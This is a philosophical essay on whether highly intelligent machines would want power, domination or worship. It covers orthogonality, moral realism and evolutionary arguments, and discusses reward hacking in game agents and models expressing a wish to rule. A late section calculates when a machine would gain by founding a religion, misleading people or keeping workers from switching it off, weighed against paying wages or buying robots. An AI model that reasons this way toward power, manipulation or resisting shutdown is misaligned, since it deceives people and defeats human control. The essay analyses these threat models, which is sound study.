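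*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a weak objection to the claim that intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any values, since the way animals became intelligent need not be the only way. It is more relevant to whether intelligence and values are independent in practice. If training ties AI systems' learning to needs, as evolution did for animals, capable systems may have some values in common. But values shaped by the need to survive would not obviously make a machine less inclined to dominate.

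### Neither domineering nor kind

If highly intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that it wants to rule or that it wishes people well. Arbital rejects both the belief that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival and the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. It should therefore be possible to build a benevolent AI, but an attempt could also fail, and the resulting AI would not become benevolent on its own.

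According to Tarsney, intelligence does not guarantee concern for human welfare or an aversion to power. But a machine without an aversion to power need not be attracted to it, just as a person who doesn't mind heights need not want to climb mountains.

The thesis also doesn't give the probability that a highly intelligent machine will care about human welfare or want to rule. Suppose people build 100 such machines. The claim that both kinds are possible is true if 99 care about human welfare and one wants to rule. It is also true if 99 want to rule and one cares about human welfare, although people would much prefer the first outcome.

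We can't predict what an agent will want from the number of possible minds alone. Arbital notes that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has some given property has that many chances to be true. This gives us equally good reason to think that minds that long to rule and minds that detest ruling are both possible. To forecast which kind will be built, we would need a further assumption, such as that goals are drawn at random, but engineers don't choose designs that way.

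### Moral truths that motivate whoever knows them

Some philosophers think intelligence and goals are connected, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then do it. *Against Coercion* (2026), for example, argues that if moral truths are objective, any rational agent, biological or digital, might recognise them as binding. On this view, an AI that recognised them would adopt them voluntarily and depart from human values only where humans had got morality wrong.

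In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) identifies three premises that this argument needs. There must be an objectively true morality (moral realism). Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it. Knowing it must also compel the agent to act on it (a strong form of moral internalism). Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

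The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

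Even internalists usually claim less than the argument needs. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalism, the opposing view, holds that this connection exists only for some agents. A stronger motivation can outweigh a minimal one. Suppose a machine judges ruling to be wrong, but assigns a utility of 10 to ruling and 1 to doing what it judges to be right. It has some motivation to refrain, as internalism requires, but it will still choose to rule. Many internalists weaken the link further by applying it only to agents that are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent machine might be neither.

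In his main reply, Dung grants internalism in its strong form. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they do deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong, because on their view a judgement that does not motivate is not a real moral judgement. The professor may be using the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that its declaration was insincere, but not that such a machine is impossible.

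A stronger form of internalism could claim that moral truths motivate any being that understands them, however we use the word "judgement". Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism" and accepts that it contradicts orthogonality. Its defenders then have to explain what a machine without moral motivation fails to understand. If the machine can predict everything humans would say about right and wrong, and can plan as well as any other, it is no less dangerous because we decline to call it intelligent or say its understanding is incomplete. The objection matters in practice only if a lack of moral motivation makes an agent worse at predicting or planning, and defenders would need evidence of that.

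If all of Häggström's premises were true and domination were always wrong, no sufficiently intelligent agent would dominate anyone. But morality might not forbid domination. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Bostrom considers the possibility that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would take control of the world out of duty, converting all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise if people could still choose the machine's values, in which it would set aside the Milky Way for humans and convert almost everything else. So even if we proved that intelligence leads to morality, we would still need to know what morality requires before we could rule out domination.

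### Whether consistency requires respect for others

Followers of Immanuel Kant have tried to derive a particular moral conclusion from reason. On the Kantian view, as described in an Oxford University Press blog post (2015), gaining knowledge should change an agent's desires, and the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. The post notes that popular debate about superintelligence follows Hume instead, and that artificial minds could begin as programs for fighting wars, exploiting stock markets or empathising with lonely humans. Different starting points do not rule out convergence, since people from very different backgrounds still agree about arithmetic. But a Kantian needs an argument that works on an agent whatever its initial desires.

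The American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered one in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Anyone who acts does so for some purpose that they regard as worth pursuing.
2. Nobody can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary.
3. Every agent must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that it must hold that others ought not to take them away.
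4. The agent's only ground for this claim is that it has purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so it contradicts itself if it denies them the same right.

Gewirth called the conclusion the principle of generic consistency. Armstrong reports that A. Kornai, who has written on the morality of AI, treats it as a worthwhile starting point. Of the arguments from reason to morality, this one would bear most directly on domination, because dominating others takes away their freedom. A machine that followed Gewirth's principle could not rule over others, though it might gather resources.

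The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A machine may need electricity and do all it can to stop people from cutting off the supply, without believing that they would be wrong to do so. Arbital suggests that a paperclip-making machine could operate by answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. Such a machine would never claim that anyone ought to do anything, so it would make no claim about its own rights that it could contradict.

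Even if Gewirth's argument is sound, an agent that dominated others might not be harmed by its inconsistency. The machine with cyclical preferences lost all its coins because a trader could exploit the cycle, but nobody can drain a machine's resources simply because it claims a right for itself and denies it to others. The pressure that removes harmful incoherence from capable systems would therefore not obviously remove this kind, and the machine, like Parfit's man, would be irrational but still very effective.

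The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes a less demanding route to respect. AI systems that can foresee consequences, make commitments and regulate their own behaviour could negotiate terms of cooperation with people that both sides would keep. They would not need feelings to do this. People already make such arrangements with governments and corporations, whose aims differ from their own. An agent with almost any goal could have a reason to accept such terms, so the argument doesn't depend on moral realism. But the restraint may not last. Armstrong observes that an AI skilled in cooperating would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

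### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. They object to the usual argument for catastrophe, which combines this premise with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They say that writers who defend the claim about control have in mind general intelligence, meaning more of the kind humans have. The conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

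They think the argument fails even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means instrumental intelligence, a Go program can be superhuman and know nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and notice that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. If it means general intelligence, a machine that can think beyond the game in this way could presumably also ask whether winning at Go is worth so much. Humans reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

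Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the usual argument suppose that it could think "The more I dominate the world, the better my chances to achieve my goals". They do not suppose it could also think that world domination would mean suppressing others, and perhaps suffering and the violation of rights. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the program should have only the first thought.

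Häggström replies that considering a thought differs from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider anything humans can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept a falsehood. Müller and Cannon's list also includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means what the program values, and the program values only winning at Go, that thought is false, because killing everyone without changing the number of wins has a utility of exactly zero.

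His reply works less well for the thought about domination, which is partly factual. AlphaGo+++ could accept that its rule would cause suffering, and a good planner would need to know this to foresee resistance. But the program would have a reason to hold back only if it cared about the suffering or if the resistance threatened its chances at Go. Müller and Cannon are right that there is no dividing line among the thoughts such a machine could have, but we can't infer from this which ones would motivate it.

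Häggström also considers whether a machine would change its final goal. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips asks whether it would do better to preserve ecosystems. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It might agree to switch if a more powerful AI offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy it otherwise. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general principle behind this reasoning, that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

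The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip-making machine couldn't move beyond its goal and see that another was better. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents deny.

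People seem to revise their deepest aims. Dung suggests that final goals in humans may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Häggström suspects that people change their goals so readily because they don't clearly know what those goals are. Either could be true, but an AI might resemble people in having vague, conflicting aims that are open to argument. Müller and Cannon's description would fit such an AI better than Häggström's. Häggström allows that how often an AI reflects on its goals may depend on its design.

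If Müller and Cannon are right, a general intelligence that found domination useful might still decide against it, but they don't show that it would. An agent that can reject bad goals through reasoning can also reject good ones, unless reflection tends towards moral truth, which depends on the contested premises about moral realism and motivation. Müller and Cannon also warn that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

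### Learning morality along with everything else

Railton's argument concerns how minds develop, so it bears more on which agents people are likely to build than on which are possible. He reasons that if engineers added ethical sensitivity to a finished intelligence, someone could remove it without damaging the intelligence. But the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may both develop from the same source, in which case removing one would damage the other.

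Some of Railton's evidence comes from child development. Infants learn to model other people's goals and beliefs because they need to predict what those people will do. At three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton also cites research showing that psychopaths tend to have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. He grants that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. But they exploit communities that other people built, and he thinks a community of such people would be poor at acquiring knowledge. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own for strategic advantage.

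Dung answers that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers, and still not care about doing what it ought to. This is a good reply to anyone who infers good goals from good moral reasoning. It doesn't fully answer Railton, because his notion of ethical sensitivity includes responding appropriately to ethical features as well as detecting them. He suggests that an artificial system could give other agents' goals some weight of their own when it decides what to do. If learning to cooperate made systems do this, they would acquire a motive along with the understanding. Whether it would depends on how the systems are trained, and research on psychopaths can't settle that. An AI might also learn from the knowledge human communities have built up, as a manipulator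 does, without having to sustain a community itself.

Evidence from humans is mixed. In an online summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong lists brilliant people whose morals varied widely, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, whom he counts as examples of genuine evil. Both are compatible with a tendency for highly intelligent people to have better morals, with some exceptions. Such a tendency would be weak evidence about machines, since great scientists share human brains and upbringings as well as intelligence.

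For AI, Dung looks instead at reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, as long as it does not come too rarely. Systems trained on video games often find ways to score that their designers never intended, and some go in circles collecting points without playing the game properly. These systems pursue pointless goals with real skill, as one would expect if the orthogonality thesis is true.

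But skill at a video game is narrow. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could train an AI system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If broad competence develops only in systems that learn to give weight to other agents, Railton could be right about most of the AI systems people build, even though a brilliant tyrant remains possible. Domination would then be a less likely goal for a capable machine, though it might still give its own aims more weight than people's interests. If almost any reward can produce broad competence, what a capable machine wants will depend on what its developers reward and what it learns from those rewards.

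## Wanting to rule or be worshipped for its own sake

If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, then a machine could want to rule or be worshipped for its own sake. To judge how likely anyone is to build such a machine, we have to know what it would care about, because "wanting power" can mean different things, some of which require much more of the agent than others.

### Power, rank and worship

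Power in the broad sense is the ability to bring about many outcomes. An agent that wanted this ability for its own sake would value it even if it never used it, much as a collector values tools that stay in their case. It wouldn't need other agents around, so a machine alone on a planet with plenty of metal and sunlight could have all the power it wanted.

An agent can have power over others only if their choices depend on what it does. A mayor has this kind of power, but she does not dominate the town, because voters can remove her and courts can overrule her. If she wanted domination for its own sake, she would resent the voters and courts even when they gave her everything she asked for.

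The philosopher Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains domination as a kind of control. One agent controls another's choice if it can hinder any of the options at will, by removing it, penalizing it or misleading the other agent about it, even if it never does so. Pettit imagines someone who finds every door open but has a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. She goes where she likes only because the doorkeeper lets her. On Pettit's view, she is unfree even if the doorkeeper is benevolent and never touches a door.

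*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that "capacity to interfere" is ambiguous. On one reading it is far too broad to capture domination as a social reality, and on the other it covers only actual interference. A mugger in an empty street can interfere with a passer-by, but his position differs from a slaveholder's. Much of the difficulty goes away if domination requires that the victim cannot check or escape the control, since the passer-by can usually go home and call the police.

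An agent can dominate without wanting to, because domination depends on what the agent is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a man who rejects patriarchy but still has unjust power over women because of his position. It also describes warehouses where algorithms assign work and penalise slow workers by cutting their paid hours or dismissing them, and where the workers typically cannot contest this. Many theorists would say that the employer dominates the workers through the software, since they think only agents can dominate. The workers' situation is the same whether or not the software wants anything.

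Status is high rank compared with others, usually in their opinion. An agent that wanted it as an end would gain nothing from an improvement that raised everyone equally. Wanting worship as an end requires more, because the agent must be able to tell minds from other things, form a view of what those minds think of it, and value their reverence for its own sake. A recording would satisfy an agent that cared only about the sound of hymns. An agent that cared only about obedience would want power over people, and their opinion of it would matter only as far as it affected their behaviour.

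Two imaginary machines show that an agent could rule without being worshipped, or the reverse. The first, a hidden controller, runs a country's electricity, water, traffic and messages, and can change anything it likes, but nobody knows it exists. People who suffer from its decisions blame bad luck. The second, an adored prisoner, sits in a sealed case in a temple and can watch millions of people kneel to it. It can't communicate with them, and the priests decide everything, including whether to leave it switched on. The table compares these two with the mayor and the machine on the empty planet.

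| | Alone on a planet | Mayor | Hidden controller | Adored prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bring things about | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power over others | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Status | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worship | No | No | No | Yes |

A machine that wanted only control would be satisfied with controlling people in secret, though a machine that wanted only worship would find that worthless. So even a good argument that machines will want control doesn't support the popular picture in which they also demand devotion.

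### Why humans want rank

Humans often want several of these things at once, which may be why the popular picture combines them. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish two kinds of high rank. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, and other primates have it too. Prestige is deference that people freely give to someone with valuable skills, in exchange for the chance to stay close and learn. They think prestige evolved along with the human capacity to learn by copying others.

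Both kinds of rank may have helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Christopher von Rueden, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan looked for this effect among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia in *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (2011). Men who were more likely to win a fight had more children within marriage than other men of their age. Men with more influence in the community also had more children, and fewer of those children died. The study covered only men in one small society, so it can't show what happened over the whole of human evolution, but the evolutionary account predicts this pattern.

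Dominance and prestige also work differently in a group. For *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), the psychologist Joey Cheng and colleagues put 191 students into small groups of strangers and asked each group to rank the supplies that would matter most after a crash landing on the moon. Students whom the others rated as either dominant or prestigious had more influence on the group's answer. The groups liked the prestigious students but followed the dominant ones without liking them much.

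Worship resembles an extreme form of prestige in which followers defer whether or not they learn anything. If the two have a common origin, the wish to be worshipped developed among beings who benefited from having admirers, and it makes little sense for an agent that never lived that way.

Evolution may also have shaped what people believe about their own ambition. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length study of how to build a benevolent AI, describes four equally able people who want to become chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to help, and wrongly but sincerely believes he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it. The tribe is good at spotting liars, so the third wins. Over many generations,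 selection would favour people who seek power while honestly believing that they do it for others.

### The argument from evolution

If the human wish to rule comes from this history, a machine without the history may lack the wish. Yudkowsky's *Mind Projection Fallacy*, in Read the Sequences, illustrates how easily people overlook this. It describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a different evolutionary history would hardly desire her. Yudkowsky thinks the artists never asked what the monster would find attractive, because they took attractiveness to be a property of the woman, like her height. His follow-up, *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, explains that attractiveness is a function of both the admirer and the admired, but the artists treated it as a function of the admired alone.

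Ruling is desirable only to agents with certain desires. Someone who feels that it is simply desirable can make the same mistake, and may think it obvious that a clever enough machine would notice its appeal and want to rule. Bostrom adds that a machine can be less like us than any alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food and injury, and it might care about its reputation if it belonged to a social species. A machine need not care about any of these.

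In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the human ability to reason comes with goals such as dominating rivals and accumulating resources because natural selection is competitive. He thinks people who expect the same of AI mistake a circuit in the brain of one primate species for the nature of intelligence.

Zador and LeCun conclude in Scientific American that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over females. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, yet only the males fight for rank, which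 shows that an intelligent animal can lack the drive to dominate. The comparison doesn't show how common that drive would be among intelligent agents that never evolved.

Yudkowsky gives the most detailed version of this argument, using the example of a punch on the nose. A human who gets punched feels the urge to punch back before thinking about it. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To arrive at retaliation by reasoning, it would have to work out that the human meant to cause damage, that hitting back might deter other attackers, and that the benefit outweighed the trouble that would follow. Even then, it would be acting on a plan rather than an urge. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to selfishness and to resentment of those in charge. Such instincts are complex mechanisms that took a very long time to evolve, and they don't appear in a computer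 program by accident.

In outline, the argument is:

1. The wish to dominate is a complex trait that intelligence does not produce by itself.
2. Humans have the wish because ancestors who gained rank left more descendants.
3. AI systems have no such ancestors.
4. So AI systems will not have the wish, unless something else gives it to them.

The premises are plausible, and the conclusion follows with the qualification at the end. Zador and LeCun drop that qualification when they say that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world. This stronger claim doesn't follow, because ruling out one cause of that desire leaves open that it could have other causes.

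The conclusion also covers only the wish to rule as an end. Yudkowsky's AI might still hit back if it calculated that this would help, and a machine might likewise seek power as a means. He even thought a benevolent AI should do so. He wrote that people fear power because humans have an innate tendency to abuse it. If only humans have that tendency, he saw no good reason why a benevolent AI shouldn't become superintelligent and acquire as much material power as possible, as fast as it could. On Pettit's account, such an AI might dominate everyone on Earth, as a benevolent doorkeeper does, even if it never wanted to.

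LeCun has recently made a different case for optimism. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview about AI and science, he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. He mentions evolution to explain why human intelligence is specialised, but not to argue that machines will lack a wish to rule. He expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants. They may solve particular problems better than the scientists do, but "we will still be their boss", because people build these tools to help themselves and will keep directing them. He is predicting how people will arrange things. Assistants who are cleverer than their professor take direction partly because they want a salary or a degree, so the comparison is reassuring only if the machines also have some reason to take direction, or at least no reason not to.

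### Whether the cleverest people rule

Zador and LeCun also write in Scientific American that the people who try to gain power are "rarely the smartest among us." They offer no evidence for this. Read literally, the claim is almost certainly true, because there are very few exceptionally clever people and most of them do other work. Knowing whether intelligence and power are correlated would be more informative.

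Intelligence is moderately correlated with leadership. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined the results of many studies and estimated a correlation of 0.27, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians were on average clearly more intelligent than the people they represented. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) examined the tests that Swedish men took at 18 for military service. The median head of a large company had scored well above average, but about 17 per cent of men scored at least as high.

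These studies are about who gets power, whereas Zador and LeCun were writing about who seeks it. Intelligent people might want power no more than anyone else but be better at getting it. This would support the claim that intelligence doesn't create the desire for power. But it would also mean that if a machine acquired that desire in some other way, its intelligence would help it get power.

Differences in intelligence among people are also a poor guide to the effects of much larger differences. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem very different to us. Across species, though, the most intelligent one does rule. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but whether they keep their forests depends on humans.

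### Other sources of the wish

Pinker, Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence can serve any goal, so it can serve the goal of ruling if somebody supplies it. Zador and LeCun expect people to turn AI into weapons. A dictator might also train a machine to control a population, and the founder of a sect might train one to demand worship. Zador and LeCun say that even in the worst case the robots will stay under human command, but a machine that has learned to want control also has a reason to resist its commander.

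Yudkowsky warned against giving an AI even a simple version of a human drive. Other instincts limit selfishness in humans, and ancestors who became a threat to their group often suffered for it. An AI that valued only itself would have none of these limits, and he compared its selfishness to that of a bacterium. A machine with only a wish to rule would also lack the limits on human tyrants, who get bored, grow fond of people and worry about what their children will think of them.

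The wish might also come from humans without anyone intending it. Bostrom notes that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing rather than from a copied brain, but this still weakens Yudkowsky's point that instincts don't appear in a program by accident. Developers don't write a model's inclinations into its code. They adjust its internal numbers until it predicts text well, and much of that text is by or about people who wanted to rule. To predict what an ambitious person would write next, the model has to capture something of how ambition works.

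A model can represent ambition without having it, just as a gentle novelist can write a convincing tyrant. But a language model that works as an agent also acts by producing text, so it matters whose conduct that text resembles. Developers train models further to behave like a helpful assistant, but this behavior does not always last, and some models have expressed a wish to rule people after narrow training on something else. Human writing is also full of disgust at tyrants, so training on it could produce an aversion to ruling as easily as a taste for it. We can't use the argument from evolution to determine which, because these systems have in a sense received the products of human evolution second-hand, through that writing.

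Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that rivalry between companies and between militaries already amounts to natural selection and will make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. Human Progress answers that people domesticate AI, much as they bred tame animals from wild ones, and will therefore shape it to be cooperative and safe.

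Neither comparison settles what will happen, because selection produces whatever traits help a system survive it. People have bred both guide dogs and fighting dogs. Yudkowsky considered a process that keeps whichever AI does best on tests of problem-solving. He thought selfishness would give no advantage there, because a system that simply wanted to solve the problem would do just as well. Other tests could favor other traits. If companies kept the chatbots that users felt most attached to, they might, without any ill intent, end up with systems that sought attachment for its own sake. That would be closer to a wish for worship than for domination.

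### Whether reason recommends power

A machine might happen to acquire the wish to rule by any of these routes. A more ambitious view is that ruling is the best thing to want, so a clear-headed agent would come to want it whatever its origins. Plato gave this view to several characters in his dialogues so that Socrates could argue against it.

In the *Gorgias*, Callicles argues that it is just by nature for the stronger to rule the weaker and take more than an equal share, because this happens among animals and between cities. He says the weak majority invented laws about equality to restrain their betters. He thinks the best life is to let one's appetites grow as large as possible and to have the means to satisfy them.

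Socrates replies that the majority, acting together, are stronger than any one superior man, so by Callicles' own test their laws, which favour equality, are just by nature. Callicles answers that by "stronger" he meant wiser and braver, but then he can no longer appeal to nature and needs another reason why the wise and brave should take more. His inference from how animals behave to how people ought to live is also doubtful, because animals cooperate and sacrifice themselves too.

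Callicles praises power as a means. He says the superior man should rule because ruling lets him satisfy his appetites. Even if Callicles is right about the best life, a machine that wants only to count grains of sand has no such appetites, and he gives it no reason to acquire them. Socrates doubts that this life is good even for humans. He compares people with boundless appetites to someone who must keep filling leaky jars, and asks whether a man with a permanent itch would be happy if he could scratch it all his life.

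Thrasymachus argues in the *Republic* that rulers make laws to suit themselves and call obedience to those laws justice. Petty thieves go to prison, he says, but people call a tyrant happy when he seizes a whole city's property and enslaves its people. Socrates answers that ruling is a skill like medicine, and that a doctor as such aims at the patient's health. Thrasymachus reasonably replies that shepherds also look after their sheep, but do so so that the sheep can be eaten. It is hard to deny that his view describes many governments. But his tyrant is happy because of the property, the impunity and the freedom to do as he likes, so this too is an argument that power is worth having for what it brings.

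In the *Gorgias*, Socrates debates Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric who admires tyrants because they can kill, banish and rob whomever they please. Socrates observes that people who drink bitter medicine want health, and that merchants who risk a sea voyage want wealth. When someone does one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing. Nobody wants killing or banishing for its own sake, he argues, only the good they expect from it. A tyrant who is wrong about what is good for him will use his power to harm himself, so the power does not benefit him. Socrates adds that anyone who hides a dagger under his arm in a crowded market can kill whomever he chooses, and Polus admits that this power is not worth having, because the killer would be punished.

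Socrates' argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that power is obviously worth wanting, but it does not show that nobody can want it as an end. Some people seem to enjoy giving orders regardless of the results, and an agent with coherent preferences can assign a high utility to ruling as easily as to health. Socrates also assumes that everyone ultimately wants what is good for them, which might not be true of a machine. His argument therefore removes a reason to expect rational agents in general to love power, but a particular agent still might.

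### Intelligence as its own goal

In his blog post *Against Orthogonality* (2013), the British philosopher Nick Land argues that advanced intelligence will aim at more intelligence. Omohundro thought almost any advanced AI would pursue certain means, such as self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources. Land claims that there are no final goals apart from such means, whereas others treat them as useful for reaching some further goal. His reason is that every final goal in nature began as a means that creatures came to pursue for itself. He also claims that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that works towards anything else. Aiming at more intelligence would be seeking power, in the broad sense, as an end, though it need not involve ruling anyone and certainly doesn't involve being adored.

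Land's claim about nature has some merit. Humans like sugar because sweet food kept their ancestors alive, and they still like it when it makes them ill. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because final goals can differ widely even if they all begin as means. Humans came to like music, gossip and other people's babies in the same way, and many of these tastes compete with the pursuit of power.

A machine may also have less need than an animal to turn means into ends. Yudkowsky argued that humans have an instinct to hit back partly because their neurons run at around 200 steps a second, which makes reasoning out each case slow. A processor runs at billions of steps a second. By his estimate, relying on instinct instead would save a machine at most 1 per cent of its time, and the machine would then sometimes hit back when this damaged its real goals. Häggström's paperclip-making machine would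 have a similar reason not to make itself love power. But this argument applies less to training, which, like evolution, doesn't look ahead and might leave a system with a liking for whatever usually earned it rewards.

Numbers make Land's claim about competition easier to assess. Suppose two machines start with one unit of resources each. One, like Land's, reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a little on paperclips each year and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the first has about 13,800 units and the second about 5,500, so the first would probably win a struggle for survival. But a machine that wants paperclips could grow as fast as Land's for 99 years by reinvesting everything, then make its paperclips in the last year.

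The competition therefore penalises impatience and goals that have to be served continuously, such as keeping a human population well fed. This is a serious worry about which agents would survive if AI systems competed without restraint. But an agent that loses ground to a rival because it spends resources on what it values has made no error of reasoning, any more than parents do when they spend money on their children instead of investing it.

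Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, takes a position between Land's and Bostrom's in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejects both the view that all goals converge as intelligence increases and the strong form of orthogonality, on which a mind divides neatly into beliefs and values, either of which can change without affecting the other. One reason she rejects the latter is that agents express their goals in concepts, and learning changes those concepts. Intelligence would then influence an agent's goals without determining them.

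A machine that wanted worship might run into this problem. Suppose it first understood worship as people sincerely saying certain words. As it learned more about minds, it would find that sincerity comes in degrees, that people can half believe something, and that habit and fear can produce the same words as reverence. It would have to decide which of these states it had wanted all along, and its original goal might not settle the question. It could choose something close to the old idea, or something its makers would hardly recognise. If Taylor is right, we should be less confident that a machine's goals will stay the same as it becomes more capable. But her argument doesn't suggest that the changes would tend towards or away from power.

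### When worshippers would be useful

A machine with no wish for worship might still seek it as a means to other goals. Devoted followers obey when nobody is watching, work without pay and recruit others. They would also object if somebody tried to switch the machine off. Rulers from the Egyptian pharaohs to the Roman emperors encouraged people to treat them as divine, but they also kept soldiers and tax collectors. Seeking worship would make sense only if the machine depended on people and had no easier way to get them to act as it wanted.

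Suppose a machine needs workers to keep its power station running, and each year of electricity is worth 100 to it. It can pay wages, which cost 10 a year and keep the station running 95 per cent of the time. Or it can spend 30 upfront to found a religion, which has a 90 per cent chance of catching on. If it does, the workers work for free and the station runs 99 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the workers become alarmed and cut off the power permanently.

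- Wages for one year: 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85
- A religion for one year: 0.9 × 0.99 × 100 − 30 = 59.1
- Wages for 20 years: 20 × 85 = 1,700
- A religion for 20 years: 0.9 × 0.99 × 2,000 − 30 = 1,752

Over a single year, the machine does better by paying wages than by founding a religion. Over 20 years the religion comes out slightly ahead, because the machine founds it only once but has to pay wages every year. If the religion's chance of success is below about 87 per cent, however, wages are better over 20 years too, and 87 per cent is a very generous estimate for a new religion that worships a computer.

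The machine may also have options that human rulers lacked. If it could spend 200 on robots that kept the station running 99 per cent of the time for 20 years, it would get 0.99 × 2,000 − 200 = 1,780, which is more than either the wages or the religion would bring. The robots would work without having to believe anything. Where the machine still needed people, it could often get their cooperation by being useful to them, or by misleading them about one particular matter, without changing what they revere. An open demand for worship would warn everyone who did not share the faith. Worshippers would be most useful to a machine that depended on people for a long time, had little to pay them with and could not easily check their work.

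## Why power is useful for many different goals

A machine that has no wish to rule might still gather power, because power would help it get whatever it does want. This argument, which is much older than computers, is compatible with the claims that reason sets no final goals and that machines did not inherit our ancestors' desire for status.

### Hobbes on power after power

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means, such as riches, friends or reputation, of getting some apparent good in the future. He thought all people had a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which he attributed to insecurity as well as greed. Many people would be content with a moderate amount of power, but they can't be sure of keeping it without getting more. He observed that even kings work to secure their power, with laws at home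 and wars abroad.

A farmer who wants only to live off one field could still end up ruling his neighbour. He might build a wall to keep out raiders, then take the neighbour's hill because raiders could attack the wall from there, then hire soldiers to hold the hill.

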